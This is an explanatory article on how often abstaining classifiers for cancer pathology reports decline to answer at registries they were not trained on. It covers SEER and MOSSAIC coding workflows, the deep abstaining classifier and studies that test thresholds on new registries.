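# How often clinical text classifiers abstain at cancer registries they were not trained on

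## Cancer registries, pathology reports and classifiers that can decline to answer

A clinical text classifier is a program that reads a medical document and assigns it to one category from a fixed list. Some classifiers can also abstain, which researchers also call rejection. When the program's answer looks too uncertain, it gives none, and a person handles the document instead. Developers tune these classifiers on documents from a few institutions so that they abstain often enough to keep errors rare but seldom enough to save staff some work. That balance may not hold at other institutions, which have different laboratories, patients and writing habits. Some of the best evidence on what happens when a classifier is moved to a new institution comes from cancer registries in the United States.

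### Registries and the reports they code

A population-based cancer registry collects data on every new case of cancer in a defined population, such as the residents of a state. Health agencies use the data to plan cancer control programs and judge whether they work (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*). In the United States, the largest federal effort of this kind is the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results program (SEER), which the National Cancer Institute has run since 1973. According to slides the institute presented in March 2024, SEER's 18 registries cover about 48% of the US population and record more than 850,000 new cases a year. Each finished case record draws on an average of 3.6 source records.

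The pathology report is the most important of those sources because pathologists confirm more than 90% of cancers by examining tissue (Hanson, 2024, *AI in Medicine*). A pathologist writes the report after studying the specimen with the naked eye and under a microscope. It is usually several pages of technical prose, with sections for the patient's history, the specimen, the microscopic findings and the diagnosis.

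Trained staff called registrars read this text and enter standard codes, and the CDC's *Natural Language Processing for Cancer Surveillance* attributes part of the delay in cancer statistics to that work. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay*, SEER allows 22 months between the end of a diagnosis year and the first report of its cases, so the public did not see the 2023 cases until April 2026. SEER has piloted a faster route that relies on automatic coding of pathology reports. The first submission came about two months after the end of the year. Ding and colleagues report that it yielded incidence rates comparable to those from the 22-month standard once statisticians adjusted for late cases.

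Registrars take their codes from the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, third edition (ICD-O-3). In a sample report from SEER's training material, a 47-year-old woman has a mass in the "(L) UOQ breast", the upper outer quadrant of the left breast, and a surgeon removes the breast and the lymph nodes under the arm. The pathologist finds a firm nodule, examines it under the microscope and diagnoses infiltrating duct carcinoma of the left breast, with metastatic carcinoma in one lymph node. The table below codes this report using the codes that *Path-BigBird* (Chandrashekar, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2024) lists for its data from six SEER registries. Each row is one task, an item that a registrar or a model must code.

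| Task | Possible codes | Code for the sample report | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | C50, breast | "left breast" |
| Subsite | 324 | C504, upper-outer quadrant of breast | "UOQ" |
| Histology (tumor type) | 626 | 8500, duct carcinoma | "infiltrating duct carcinoma" |
| Laterality | 7 | 2, left | "left breast" |
| Behavior | 4 | 3, malignant and invasive | "infiltrating" |

Some studies add a sixth task, grade, which records how abnormal the tumor cells look. The number of histologies also varies by data set, with a minimum of 547.

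Even in this tidy example, the quadrant appears only as an abbreviation in the opening history, and the final diagnosis omits it. A coder who skipped the history would have to use C509 (breast, not otherwise specified).

The codes are also unevenly distributed. Breast cancer accounts for 27% of the training reports that Chandrashekar and colleagues used, and two histologies, adenocarcinoma and duct carcinoma, account for almost 39%. Hundreds of other histologies make up the rest, so a model trains on few examples of most of them.

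### Labels that belong to the tumor

Registries assign codes to a tumor, and every report about that tumor gets the same codes. A model that reads one report at a time may therefore lack the information it needs to choose the right ones. Suppose the woman in the example later has a second lymph node biopsied, and the new report mentions only carcinoma in a node. The correct site code is still C50 (breast), but a model given only the new report could easily choose C77, the code for lymph nodes.

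In *Using case-level context to classify cancer pathology reports*, Gao, Alawad and colleagues (2020) examined 200 reports that their model had misclassified. The model was a hierarchical self-attention network (HiSAN), a neural network that combines words into lines and lines into a document. Their data came from the Louisiana and Kentucky registries and, after they excluded tumors with a single report, comprised 431,433 reports on 135,436 tumors, or 3.2 per tumor. The experts who assigned the labels could consult radiology reports and clinical notes that the model never received. In 80 of the 200 misclassified reports, the text either held no information about the true site or mentioned two or more sites. The other 120 mostly involved neighboring organs with overlapping vocabulary, such as the colon and the rectosigmoid junction. When the researchers tried to code these 120 themselves,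 they made the same mistake as the model more often than not.

When the model could also use the tumor's other reports, it corrected 61 of the 80 reports in the first group and 35 of the 120 in the second. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.0% on site and from 73.1% to 85.7% on grade. Some errors therefore come from missing text, and better interpretation of the same report would not fix them, so a model that must work from a single report is often right to abstain.

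### Abstention in numbers

In an invented example, a model codes the cancer site of 1,000 reports from its training registries, meaning the registries whose reports its developers used to train and tune it. When it must code every report, it gets 900 right, so its *baseline accuracy* is 90%.

The developers now let the model abstain. For each report, they compute a *confidence score* from the model's output, often the probability the model assigns to its top answer, and use it to rank the reports by how likely the model's answers are to be right. They then choose a *threshold*, and the model abstains on every report that scores at or below it. If the model answers 700 of 1,000 reports and gets 679 right, its *abstention rate* (the share of reports without an answer) is 30% and its *coverage* (the share with an answer) is 70%. Its *retained accuracy*, the share of answered reports it gets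 right, is 679/700, or 97%.

This improvement requires a registrar to code the 300 declined reports by hand, including 221 that the model would have coded correctly. Declining the other 79 keeps wrong codes out of the registry's files.

A *frozen rule* is a model and its abstention setting, both fixed on the training registries and applied unchanged elsewhere. A *new registry* is one that supplied no reports for training or tuning. The table continues the invented example with two new registries that adopt the frozen rule.

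| | Training registries | New registry A | New registry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Abstention rate | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Coverage | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Correct answers among reports answered | 679 of 700 | 528 of 550 | 651 of 700 |
| Retained accuracy | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Wrong codes entered | 21 | 22 | 49 |

Baseline accuracy falls by the same amount at both new registries. At A, the model abstains more, so staff have 150 extra reports to code, but the number of wrong codes barely changes. At B, the workload is the same as at the training registries, but the number of wrong codes more than doubles. A manager who tracked only the abstention rate would worry about A but not B.

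The theory of classifiers that can decline to answer is older than the neural networks that now use it. C. K. Chow, working on character recognition in 1957 and again in 1970, showed that the best rule rejects an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a cutoff, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the modern theory of selective classification in 2010 and described the trade-off between risk and coverage.

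A risk-coverage curve displays that trade-off. For a threshold *t* and *n* reports:

- coverage(*t*) = (reports with a score above *t*) / *n*
- risk(*t*) = (wrong answers among reports with a score above *t*) / (reports with a score above *t*)

Risk is therefore 100% minus retained accuracy. Each value of the threshold *t* gives one point on the curve, and raising *t* from low to high traces all of it. In the example, risk is 10% at full coverage and 3% at 70% coverage. Risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks if the confidence score ranks reports well. If the score is uninformative, the curve is flat and abstention only creates work. At a new registry, the curve can change, and the same threshold can give a different coverage.

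The National Cancer Institute described a model that detects metastatic disease in pathology reports. On 5,389 test reports, its accuracy was 90% with no abstention. When it abstained on 9% of the reports, its accuracy on the rest was 94%. Abstaining therefore reduced the number of errors from about 540 to 290 and sent about 485 reports to people.

### How SEER uses these models

The models in routine use come from MOSSAIC (Modeling Outcomes using Surveillance Data and Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Cancer), a joint project of the National Cancer Institute and the US Department of Energy. The department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory leads the technical work. The Georgia, Utah and Louisiana registries were the first to use automatic coding, starting between May and August 2021. By September 2024 the service ran in 22 registries, four of them outside SEER.

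SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter in the user manual for its shared data management system, describes two models. One screens incoming reports for cancers that the registry must record. The other outputs proposed codes for site, subsite, histology, behavior and laterality, along with six true-or-false flags. The first flag covers the whole report. It is true when the model's confidence is at its highest level, and the software then enters the codes without human review. The other five flags each cover one field. If the report-wide flag is false but the field flags are true, the software may still enter the codes, but it sends a random sample to registrars for quality control. That sample was 10% in 2023, according to SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023).

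When the model can identify the site but not the subsite, the software usually adds a 9 to the site code, which turns C50 into C509. This is a kind of partial abstention, in which the registry accepts a less specific code and a registrar doesn't have to code the subsite. If the flag for any other field is false, the whole report goes to a person, who sees up to three suggestions per field in order of confidence. SEER warns users that the scores beside these suggestions are not probabilities and that all the suggestions may be wrong. At the registries' request, some combinations of site and histology always go to a person, so the share of reports that staff must code depends on local policy as well as on the model.

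For reports with a true report-wide flag, SEER puts accuracy above 97% both for each field and for all fields combined. If "combined" means that every field must be right, the second condition is much stricter than the first. If five fields were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, all five would be right on only 86% of reports.

SEER does not explain in the manual why the figure is 97% and not 95% or 99%, but the workflow gives a good reason for a high bar. No one checks an auto-coded report before the software uses its codes to decide whether the report belongs to a known tumor or a new one. A coding error can therefore attach the report to the wrong case as well as mislabel it.

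Chandrashekar and colleagues tested the HiSAN, without letting it abstain, on the most recently diagnosed tumors from their six registries. It was right on 97.6% of reports for behavior, 92.8% for site, 92.1% for laterality, 79.3% for histology and 70.7% for subsite. Only behavior met the 97% standard. Accuracy for histology and subsite was so far below it that a model held to the standard on every field has to decline most reports.

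In March 2024 the National Cancer Institute reported that the service auto-coded 23–27% of pathology reports, at an accuracy above 98%, and saved about 14,000 hours of staff time a year. The institute aimed to reach 50% by the end of 2024. In a talk that September, Hanson, who leads Oak Ridge's part of the project, put the share at about 32%, or some 270,000 reports, again at an accuracy above 98%. A later slide in the same talk repeated the old range of 23–27%, so the share may not have risen. An increase is still plausible, because SEER staff had expected in 2023 that a version able to read a tumor's reports together would raise the share, and the production model worked that way by the time of Hanson's talk.

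These numbers imply an abstention rate between 68% and 77%. SEER's December 2025 manual gives accuracy but not coverage, and the latest public figure for coverage appears to be in Hanson's talk.

Most registries that rely on the service are new registries as defined above. In 2024, 22 registries used MOSSAIC's models, but MOSSAIC held reports from only seven. Corrections by registrars at the other registries do not automatically improve the model. SEER staff said in 2023 that the Department of Energy received data only from registries that had an agreement with Oak Ridge, in packages sent twice a year.

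### Three ways in which registries differ

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Three kinds matter most for registries.

The first is wording, since pathologists write even simple findings in different ways. *Development of message passing-based graph convolutional networks for classifying cancer pathology reports*, a study of four SEER registries, lists several ways of recording grade 3, among them "histologic grade: 3" and "histologic grade (mbr) 3". If a laboratory favors a form that is rare in the training data, this can lower the model's confidence and raise the abstention rate. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a model for the Kentucky registry on the assumption that diagnostic terms there may differ from those in Seattle. They suspect similar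 variation among laboratories within Kentucky, but they did not measure the difference in wording directly.

Registries also differ in *case mix*, the proportions of cancer types among their reports, and in how far the cancers have spread. Both differences can affect how often a classifier abstains. According to Hanson, 18% of Seattle's reports and 31% of New Jersey's described metastatic disease in a set of 60,471 reports that registrars had annotated. Hanson's metastasis model abstained on 48% of metastatic reports and 18% of non-metastatic ones, so a mix like New Jersey's would raise the model's abstention rate even if every report were written in Seattle's style. The mix can also change within one registry. SEER (2025) noted at an April 2025 meeting that several registries were adding feeds of unfiltered reports, which bring in many documents unrelated to a reportable cancer.

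The third difference is in coding rules, and it is the hardest for a model to detect because the same text can have different correct answers at different registries. Participants at the April 2025 meeting discussed a genomic test report with a final diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia and no date of diagnosis. Seattle's representative considered such a report potentially reportable. New York's representative would have classed it as non-reportable because the registry would receive other pathology results for a reportable case. A model that had learned Seattle's practice could, with full confidence, misclassify such a report in New York.

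Coding rules also change over time. Savista's *The Informer* (2026) noted that SEER revised its instructions for coding ductal adenocarcinoma, histology code 8500, in July 2026. An older change may have affected the data of Chandrashekar and colleagues. Code 8523, for certain mixed breast carcinomas, makes up 1.89% of their training reports but only 0.10% of reports on the most recently diagnosed tumors. A disease seldom disappears that fast, so a new coding rule is the likelier explanation. A model trained on the older reports would have learned to assign 8523 to text that registrars now code differently, and nothing in the text would cause it to abstain.

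## A network trained to abstain, moved from Louisiana and Kentucky to Utah and New Jersey

In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pathology reports from the Louisiana and Kentucky registries, then ran it without further training on reports from Utah and New Jersey. At the new registries it abstained more often on five of six tasks. Its accuracy on the reports it did answer still fell on all six, because the extra abstention did not offset the increase in wrong answers.

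The classifier is a *deep abstaining classifier* (DAC), a neural network with one extra output meaning "no answer". A DAC learns which reports to decline while it learns to code them, whereas an ordinary classifier abstains through a threshold that its developers set after training. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* compares the two approaches. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) introduced the DAC for images with unreliable labels. Registry labels can be unreliable in a similar way, since they are assigned to the tumor rather than to each report. According to *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026), a later DAC now codes reports for SEER registries.

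### A price for abstaining

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when its output fits the correct answer badly. For a task with *k* possible codes, the DAC's loss on one training report is

L = (1 − pₖ₊₁) × [−Σ tᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pₖ₊₁))] + α log(1 / (1 − pₖ₊₁))

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to code *i*, and pₖ₊₁ is the probability it gives to abstaining. The label tᵢ is 1 for the code the registry assigned and 0 for all others, so only one term of the sum remains. The developers control the constant α, which is zero or larger.

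The formula is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let *q* = 1 − pₖ₊₁, the total probability that the network puts on answering. Let *H* = −log(p / *q*), where p is the probability of the correct code. *H* is the conditional cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss that the network would incur if it had to answer. It is 0 when the network is certain of the correct code and grows as that code looks less likely. The loss becomes

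L = *qH* + α log(1/*q*)

The first term penalizes bad answers, and abstaining reduces this penalty by making *q* smaller. The second term is the penalty for abstaining, which is zero when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

For a report with a given *H*, calculus gives the value of *q* at which the two costs balance. The derivative of the loss with respect to *q* is *H* − α/*q*, which is zero at

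*q* = α/*H*

The second derivative, α/*q*², is positive, so this point is a minimum. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, the solution applies only if *H* is larger than α. Otherwise the loss is lowest at *q* = 1, and the network should not abstain. Thulasidasan and colleagues give the equivalent condition for training: each update raises the abstention output if α is smaller than *qH*.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the network, if it had to answer, would give the correct site a probability of 20%. With natural logarithms, *H* is 1.61. The loss is 1.61 if the network answers outright (*q* = 1) and 1.31 if it abstains almost completely (*q* = 0.1). The loss is lowest, at 1.08, when *q* = 0.5/1.61 = 0.31, so the network should put 69% of its probability on abstaining. The table gives the same calculation for four kinds of report and two values of α.

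| Probability of the correct site if the network had to answer | *H* | Probability of abstaining, α = 0.5 | Probability of abstaining, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 28% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 69% | 38% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 83% | 67% |

The network abstains on a report when the abstention output is larger than the output for any code. At α = 0.5, it therefore abstains on the last two kinds of report in the table and assigns codes to the first two. If the last two kinds make up 200 of every 1,000 reports at the training registries, the abstention rate is 20%. If they make up 300 of every 1,000 at a new registry, the rate is 30% with the same α, because α sets the penalty for abstaining but does not fix how often the network abstains. Dhaubhadel and colleagues also warn that one value of α can give different abstention rates on different data.

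The calculation needs a correct code, which is available only during training. Reports that the network can't distinguish get the same outputs, and the best *q* for such a group is α divided by the group's average *H*. The network learns to associate certain kinds of text with abstention. Its output for a new report depends only on the text and the learned weights, not on α or a correct code, so it can abstain on an unfamiliar problem only if the text resembles text that was hard to classify in training.

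Developers who want a fixed abstention rate need a different training method. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021) describes one that keeps adjusting α until the network abstains on a chosen share of its training samples, from 10% to 90%. Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, describe a variant of the DAC that replaces the penalty for abstaining with α times the squared difference between a preset rate and the rate in the current batch of training data. Both methods control the rate only during training, so it may not stay at the chosen level on data from elsewhere.

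### What a DAC can learn to avoid

When the network mostly abstains on a report, the factor *q* scales down the classification loss, so that report has less influence on how the network learns to assign codes. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that the network still learns, because no training step on a report lowers the output for that report's correct code.

They also proved that if α stays constant and training continues indefinitely, the abstention rate ends at either 0% or 100%. A large network can memorize even random labels. Once it has memorized them, *H* is below α on every training report and abstaining no longer lowers the loss. If α is close to zero, the network may instead abstain on everything, which removes the signal it needs to learn. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore trained without abstention at first, then set α low and raised it in steps. This prevented the network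 from abstaining on everything but not from memorizing, so developers must also use separate validation data to decide when to stop training.

Their image experiments show what the network can learn before it starts to memorize. In one, they put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. The DAC learned to abstain on smudged test images and on few others. In another, they randomized the labels of all monkey pictures, and the DAC abstained on about 80% of the monkey pictures in the test set. An ordinary network labeled many of these pictures with a probability of at least 90%, and most of those labels were wrong, so a confidence threshold would not have caught these errors.

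Mentions of metastasis in pathology reports may signal an unreliable label, as the smudge did in the image experiments. The smudge meant the same thing in the training and test sets, but the wording that signals an unreliable label in Louisiana may be less common in Utah or may not mean the same thing there.

### The test on two new registries

Dhaubhadel and colleagues had about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. They trained the network on 60% of them, used 20% to set α and other tuning parameters, and kept the remaining 20%, about 64,000 reports, for testing. The network assigned codes for all six tasks at once, with 547 possible codes for histology and 314 for subsite.

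The convolutional network read at most 1,500 words of a report, represented each word as 300 numbers, and searched for informative sequences of three, four and five words, with 300 detectors for each length. The results went to six output layers, one for each task, each with its own abstention output. The network could therefore code a tumor's histology while abstaining on its site.

The researchers tuned the network toward two goals of the National Cancer Institute and the registries: retained accuracy of at least 95% on each task and an abstention rate of no more than 50%. If the network could not meet both, they gave priority to answering reports. An earlier version of the paper set the accuracy goal at 97%. The documentation for CANDLE, a deep learning software library, describes a routine for this kind of tuning. The routine lowers α, which reduces the penalty for abstaining, when accuracy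 on the answered samples is below a set minimum. It raises α when the abstention rate exceeds a set maximum.

After tuning the network, Dhaubhadel and colleagues froze every parameter, including α. They then ran the network on the Louisiana and Kentucky test reports and on reports from Utah and New Jersey.

| Task | Baseline accuracy, Louisiana–Kentucky | Abstention rate, Louisiana–Kentucky | Abstention rate, Utah–New Jersey | Retained accuracy, Louisiana–Kentucky | Retained accuracy, Utah–New Jersey |
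|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 97.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 97.85% | 96.63% |
| Site | 91.98% | 24.46% | 28.90% | 98.80% | 98.05% |
| Laterality | 91.34% | 43.94% | 48.19% | 98.45% | 97.36% |
| Histology | 77.57% | 38.75% | 47.36% | 90.27% | 87.88% |
| Grade | 76.71% | 24.09% | 29.70% | 83.35% | 78.20% |
| Subsite | 65.11% | 20.41% | 21.72% | 73.72% | 71.40% |

At the training registries, abstention cut the number of wrong site codes per 100,000 reports from about 8,000 with the baseline network to about 900 with the DAC. The DAC left about 24,500 of every 100,000 reports to people. The baseline network would have coded most of those correctly, since it made only about 8,000 errors in all.

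Harder tasks did not always have higher abstention rates. Subsite was the hardest task, with a baseline accuracy of 65%, yet the network declined fewer reports on subsite than on site, and it missed the accuracy goal for subsite by more than 20 points. A low abstention rate can mean that a task is easy or that the developers penalized abstention heavily. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) tuned a later DAC to 97% accuracy on every task, and it had to decline most reports on subsite to reach that level.

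The abstention rate is also misleading for behavior, but for a different reason. The training procedure in the 2025 study treats a task as finished if it exceeds its accuracy target with no abstention. The baseline network already exceeded the target for behavior, so tuning did not need to make the DAC abstain. In Utah and New Jersey, the share of wrong behavior codes rose from 2.15% to 3.37%, but the abstention rate stayed at 0.00%.

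### More abstention and more errors

The number of answered reports also changed between the registries, so retained accuracy alone does not give the number of wrong codes in each registry's files. A better comparison is errors per 100,000 incoming reports:

errors = 100,000 × (1 − abstention rate) × (1 − retained accuracy)

For the site task in Louisiana and Kentucky, this is 100,000 × 0.7554 × 0.0120, or about 906. In Utah and New Jersey, it is 100,000 × 0.7110 × 0.0195, or about 1,386. The next table applies the formula to all six tasks.

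| Task | Wrong codes per 100,000 reports, Louisiana–Kentucky | Wrong codes per 100,000 reports, Utah–New Jersey | Increase in wrong codes | Extra reports declined per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 2,150 | 3,370 | 57% | 0 |
| Site | 906 | 1,386 | 53% | 4,440 |
| Laterality | 869 | 1,368 | 57% | 4,250 |
| Histology | 5,960 | 6,380 | 7% | 8,610 |
| Grade | 12,639 | 15,325 | 21% | 5,610 |
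| Subsite | 20,916 | 22,388 | 7% | 1,310 |

For site, registrars in Utah and New Jersey would have had to code 4,440 more reports by hand, and their files would still have contained 480 more errors. The extra abstentions came closest to preventing extra errors for histology, where the network abstained on 8,610 more reports and the number of errors rose by only 7%.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude that the model "generalizes well across different registries", with slightly more abstention. Their conclusion is reasonable under the 95% goal, which the network met for behavior, site and laterality in all four states. Its site accuracy of 98.05% is high for a network not trained on reports from either new registry. Under the earlier 97% goal, the network would have passed on behavior at the training registries and failed at the new ones. The conclusion is much harder to defend for grade, where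 abstention rose by 5.6 points and accuracy fell by 5.2.

The fall in accuracy from 98.80% to 98.05% is less than one percentage point, but the share of wrong answers rose by more than half, from 1.20% to 1.95%. The rise in wrong answers is the more important comparison where software enters codes without human review.

Part of the difference may come from an easier test on the Louisiana and Kentucky reports. Dhaubhadel and colleagues describe how they divided the reports but mention no rule for keeping all reports on one tumor in the same set. If some tumors had reports in both the training and test sets, the network may have recognized details it had already been trained on with the correct code. This could not happen with tumors from Utah or New Jersey.

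The results also lack a baseline accuracy for Utah and New Jersey, so two explanations remain possible. If baseline accuracy for cancer site fell from 92% to, say, 88%, the new reports were harder and the DAC caught many of the additional errors. If it stayed at 92%, the network had become worse at choosing which answers to withhold. A registry would need better training data in the first case, but might only need to retune the network on local reports in the second.

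Even without this number, the risk-coverage curve appears to have become worse. In Utah and New Jersey, the network answered fewer reports on five tasks and got a larger share of those answers wrong. Answering fewer reports would not normally raise the error rate if the curve had stayed the same. The researchers published only one point per task for the new registries, which is too few to draw the new curve or to find a setting that would have restored the original accuracy.

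They also combined the results from Utah and New Jersey, which could hide a good result in one state and a poor one in the other. They did not give the number of reports from either state. That number matters most for site, where accuracy changed least. A drop of 0.75 points could easily be due to chance with 1,000 reports, but is unlikely to be with 10,000.

### When a report needs several codes

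A registry usually needs more than one code from a report. Dhaubhadel and colleagues therefore counted a report as answered only if the network answered every task in a given combination, and as correct only if all those answers were right.

| Tasks combined | Abstention rate, Louisiana–Kentucky | Abstention rate, Utah–New Jersey | Retained accuracy, Louisiana–Kentucky | Retained accuracy, Utah–New Jersey |
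|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, behavior | 24.46% | 28.90% | 96.61% | 94.56% |
| Site, histology | 49.40% | 56.12% | 90.20% | 87.88% |
| Site, behavior, histology | 49.39% | 56.12% | 89.51% | 86.41% |
| Site, behavior, laterality | 50.81% | 53.55% | 95.64% | 93.87% |
| Site, behavior, grade | 40.77% | 47.68% | 82.46% | 76.78% |
| Site, behavior, histology, laterality | 66.83% | 70.76% | 90.06% | 88.55% |
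| Site, behavior, histology, laterality, grade | 72.24% | 76.45% | 76.06% | 67.89% |

The joint abstention rate can exceed the rate for any single task because the network declines different reports on different tasks. In Louisiana and Kentucky, it declined 24.46% of reports on site and 38.75% on histology. The joint rate would have been 38.75% if every report declined on site had also been declined on histology, and 63.21% if none had. The actual rate was 49.40%, so the network declined 13.8% of reports on both tasks, 10.7% on site alone and 24.9% on histology alone.

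The overlap may be only partial because a report can be clear about one feature of a cancer but not another. For example, a lymph node biopsy may clearly show adenocarcinoma but not where the cancer began. A lung biopsy may leave no doubt about the organ but contain too little tissue to identify the type of tumor.

Abstentions on site and histology overlapped somewhat more than they would by chance. If they had been independent, the joint rate would have been 53.7%. Some reports, perhaps very short or confusing ones, are evidently difficult to classify on both tasks.

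Coding behavior as well as site adds errors but no abstentions. In Utah and New Jersey, site and behavior were each more than 95% accurate, but both codes were correct on only 94.56% of the reports the model answered. The model would have met a 95% accuracy requirement for the pair in Louisiana and Kentucky, but not in these two states.

The move reduced the network's performance most on the largest combination, all five items together. The network would have coded all five correctly on about 21,100 of every 100,000 reports at the training registries and about 16,000 at the new ones, or 24% fewer. It abstained on 72% of reports at the training registries and 76% at the new ones, far above the 50% limit, which was supposed to count abstention on one task as abstention on all. The network met that limit only for single tasks and some of the smaller combinations.

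Two of the published baseline accuracies for these combinations need correcting. The paper lists 76.71% for site with behavior and 90.06% for site with histology. The second figure is impossible because histology alone had a baseline accuracy of 77.57%. Both figures would be plausible if swapped.

### Words that led the network to abstain

To find out why the network abstained from coding a report's site, Dhaubhadel and colleagues used Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). This method removes random sets of words from a report, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simpler model to the results. Each word gets a weight, which is positive if the word supports the model's decision and negative if it counts against it. The team used 100,000 altered copies per report. In their 2025 study, they found that the software's default of 5,000 was too few for long pathology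 reports, because the explanations changed from one run to the next.

The researchers compared 320 correctly coded reports with 320 declined reports for each of three cancers. The table gives the number of declined reports in which a word or word stem favored abstention.

| Word or stem | Breast (of 320) | Lung (of 320) | Prostate (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metast" | 85 | 78 | 75 |
| "primary" | 54 | 54 | 25 |
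| "lymph" | 51 | 37 | 50 |
| "node" | 8 | 18 | 23 |
| "malignan" | 70 | 39 | 28 |
| Name of the organ | 15 | 84 | 200 |

Of the possible causes of abstention, metastasis has the most consistent support. For each cancer, the stem "metast" favored abstention in about a quarter of the reports the network declined to classify. An earlier version of the paper attributed 62% of prostate abstentions to metastasis, but its counts give 23%.

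A simple word search would have missed much of this effect. In the breast cancer sample, "metast" appeared in 155 of the correctly coded reports and 171 of the declined ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But LIME marked it as important in 38 of those 155 correctly coded reports and 131 of those 171 declined ones. The surrounding words evidently matter, since a report that rules out metastasis contains the same stem as one that diagnoses it.

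Dhaubhadel and colleagues also name lymph nodes as a cause of abstention, but the evidence is mixed. "Lymph" favored abstention in 37 to 51 of the declined reports for each cancer. "Node" usually had the opposite effect in breast cancer. LIME identified it as important in 113 declined reports, but it favored abstention in only eight. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes along with a breast tumor, so the word may help the network recognize an ordinary breast cancer report.

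The organ names are harder to explain because "breast" seldom favored abstention, as expected of a word that points to the correct site, while "prostate" favored it in 200 of the 320 prostate reports the network declined. The network may have learned that "prostate" also appears in reports on neighboring organs, such as the bladder, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

The researchers also attribute some abstentions to reports that mention several cancer sites. When they examined LIME's explanations by hand, they found reports that had no information about the correct code, contained conflicting information, or contradicted the label. They did not count how often each problem occurred, because that would have required experts to review many reports. They published no separate LIME results for Utah and New Jersey, so it is unknown whether metastatic disease explains why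 the network abstained on more reports there.

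## A threshold set for 97% accuracy, tested on a registry left out of training

Dhaubhadel and colleagues built abstention into the training of their network. In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (2022), De Angeli, Gao and colleagues instead trained ordinary classifiers, then set abstention thresholds that gave 97% accuracy on reports from the training registries. When they tested the classifiers with these thresholds on a registry that had supplied no training reports, accuracy fell short of 97% on four of five tasks.

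The reports came from the Louisiana, Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey, Seattle and New Mexico registries, which the researchers numbered R1 to R6 to hide their identities. Five registries supplied 1,525,545 reports for training and validation, and the sixth, R4, supplied 441,732 for testing. The convolutional network closely resembled the one in the Utah and New Jersey test but had no abstention output. The network coded site, subsite, laterality, histology and behavior, with 326 possible subsites and 639 histologies.

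The 97% target came from the registries. According to De Angeli and colleagues, the registries in Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey, Washington and New Mexico required a model to reach 97% accuracy on a standard test set before they would deploy it.

### Choosing the threshold

The confidence score was the probability that the network gave to its top answer. The researchers searched for a threshold on each task in four steps:

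1. They listed 999 candidate thresholds, from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001.
2. For each candidate, they set aside the validation reports that scored below it and calculated accuracy on the rest.
3. They chose the smallest candidate that gave an accuracy of at least 97%.
4. They applied this threshold unchanged to R4 and recorded coverage and retained accuracy.

Coverage can only fall as the threshold rises, so the smallest threshold that meets the target gives the highest coverage. The threshold is usually not 0.97. If a network is overconfident, many answers with a score of 0.97 or more are wrong, so the threshold has to be higher.

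Suppose there are 10,000 validation reports. At a threshold of 0.899, the network classifies 3,010 of them and gets 2,918 right, or 96.9%. At 0.900, it classifies 3,000 and gets 2,910 right, or 97%, so the search selects 0.900. Of the ten reports with scores between the two thresholds, the network classifies only eight correctly. The 97% is therefore an average over very reliable classifications with scores near 1 and much less reliable ones just above the threshold. If a new registry has relatively more reports just above the threshold, retained accuracy falls below 97% even if accuracy at each score is unchanged.

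### Results at R4

The table compares three classifiers, each with its own thresholds. The single-network figures are averages over 1,000 networks trained on the same reports. The ensemble combines the answers of all 1,000, and the student is one network trained to imitate the ensemble.

| Task | Coverage, single network | Coverage, student | Coverage, ensemble | Retained accuracy, single network | Retained accuracy, student | Retained accuracy, ensemble |
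|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 90.62% | 91.10% | 92.17% | 96.06% | 96.27% | 96.19% |
| Subsite | 34.52% | 36.33% | 39.00% | 94.43% | 94.82% | 94.55% |
| Laterality | 87.83% | 88.49% | 89.60% | 96.05% | 96.19% | 96.10% |
| Histology | 23.87% | 27.20% | 34.16% | 95.12% | 95.84% | 95.78% |
| Behavior | 99.46% | 99.98% | 99.42% | 97.69% | 97.60% | 98.00% |

On the histology task, the single network abstained on about three-quarters of the reports and still fell short of the 97% accuracy target on the rest. It classified 105,441 reports and got about 5,150 wrong, compared with the roughly 3,160 it would have got wrong at 97% accuracy. The next table gives the same calculation for every task, with numbers rounded to the nearest ten.

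| Task | Reports answered by the single network | Wrong codes | Wrong codes at 97% accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 400,300 | 15,770 | 12,010 | +3,760 |
| Subsite | 152,490 | 8,490 | 4,570 | +3,920 |
| Laterality | 387,970 | 15,320 | 11,640 | +3,680 |
| Histology | 105,440 | 5,150 | 3,160 | +1,990 |
| Behavior | 439,350 | 10,150 | 13,180 | −3,030 |

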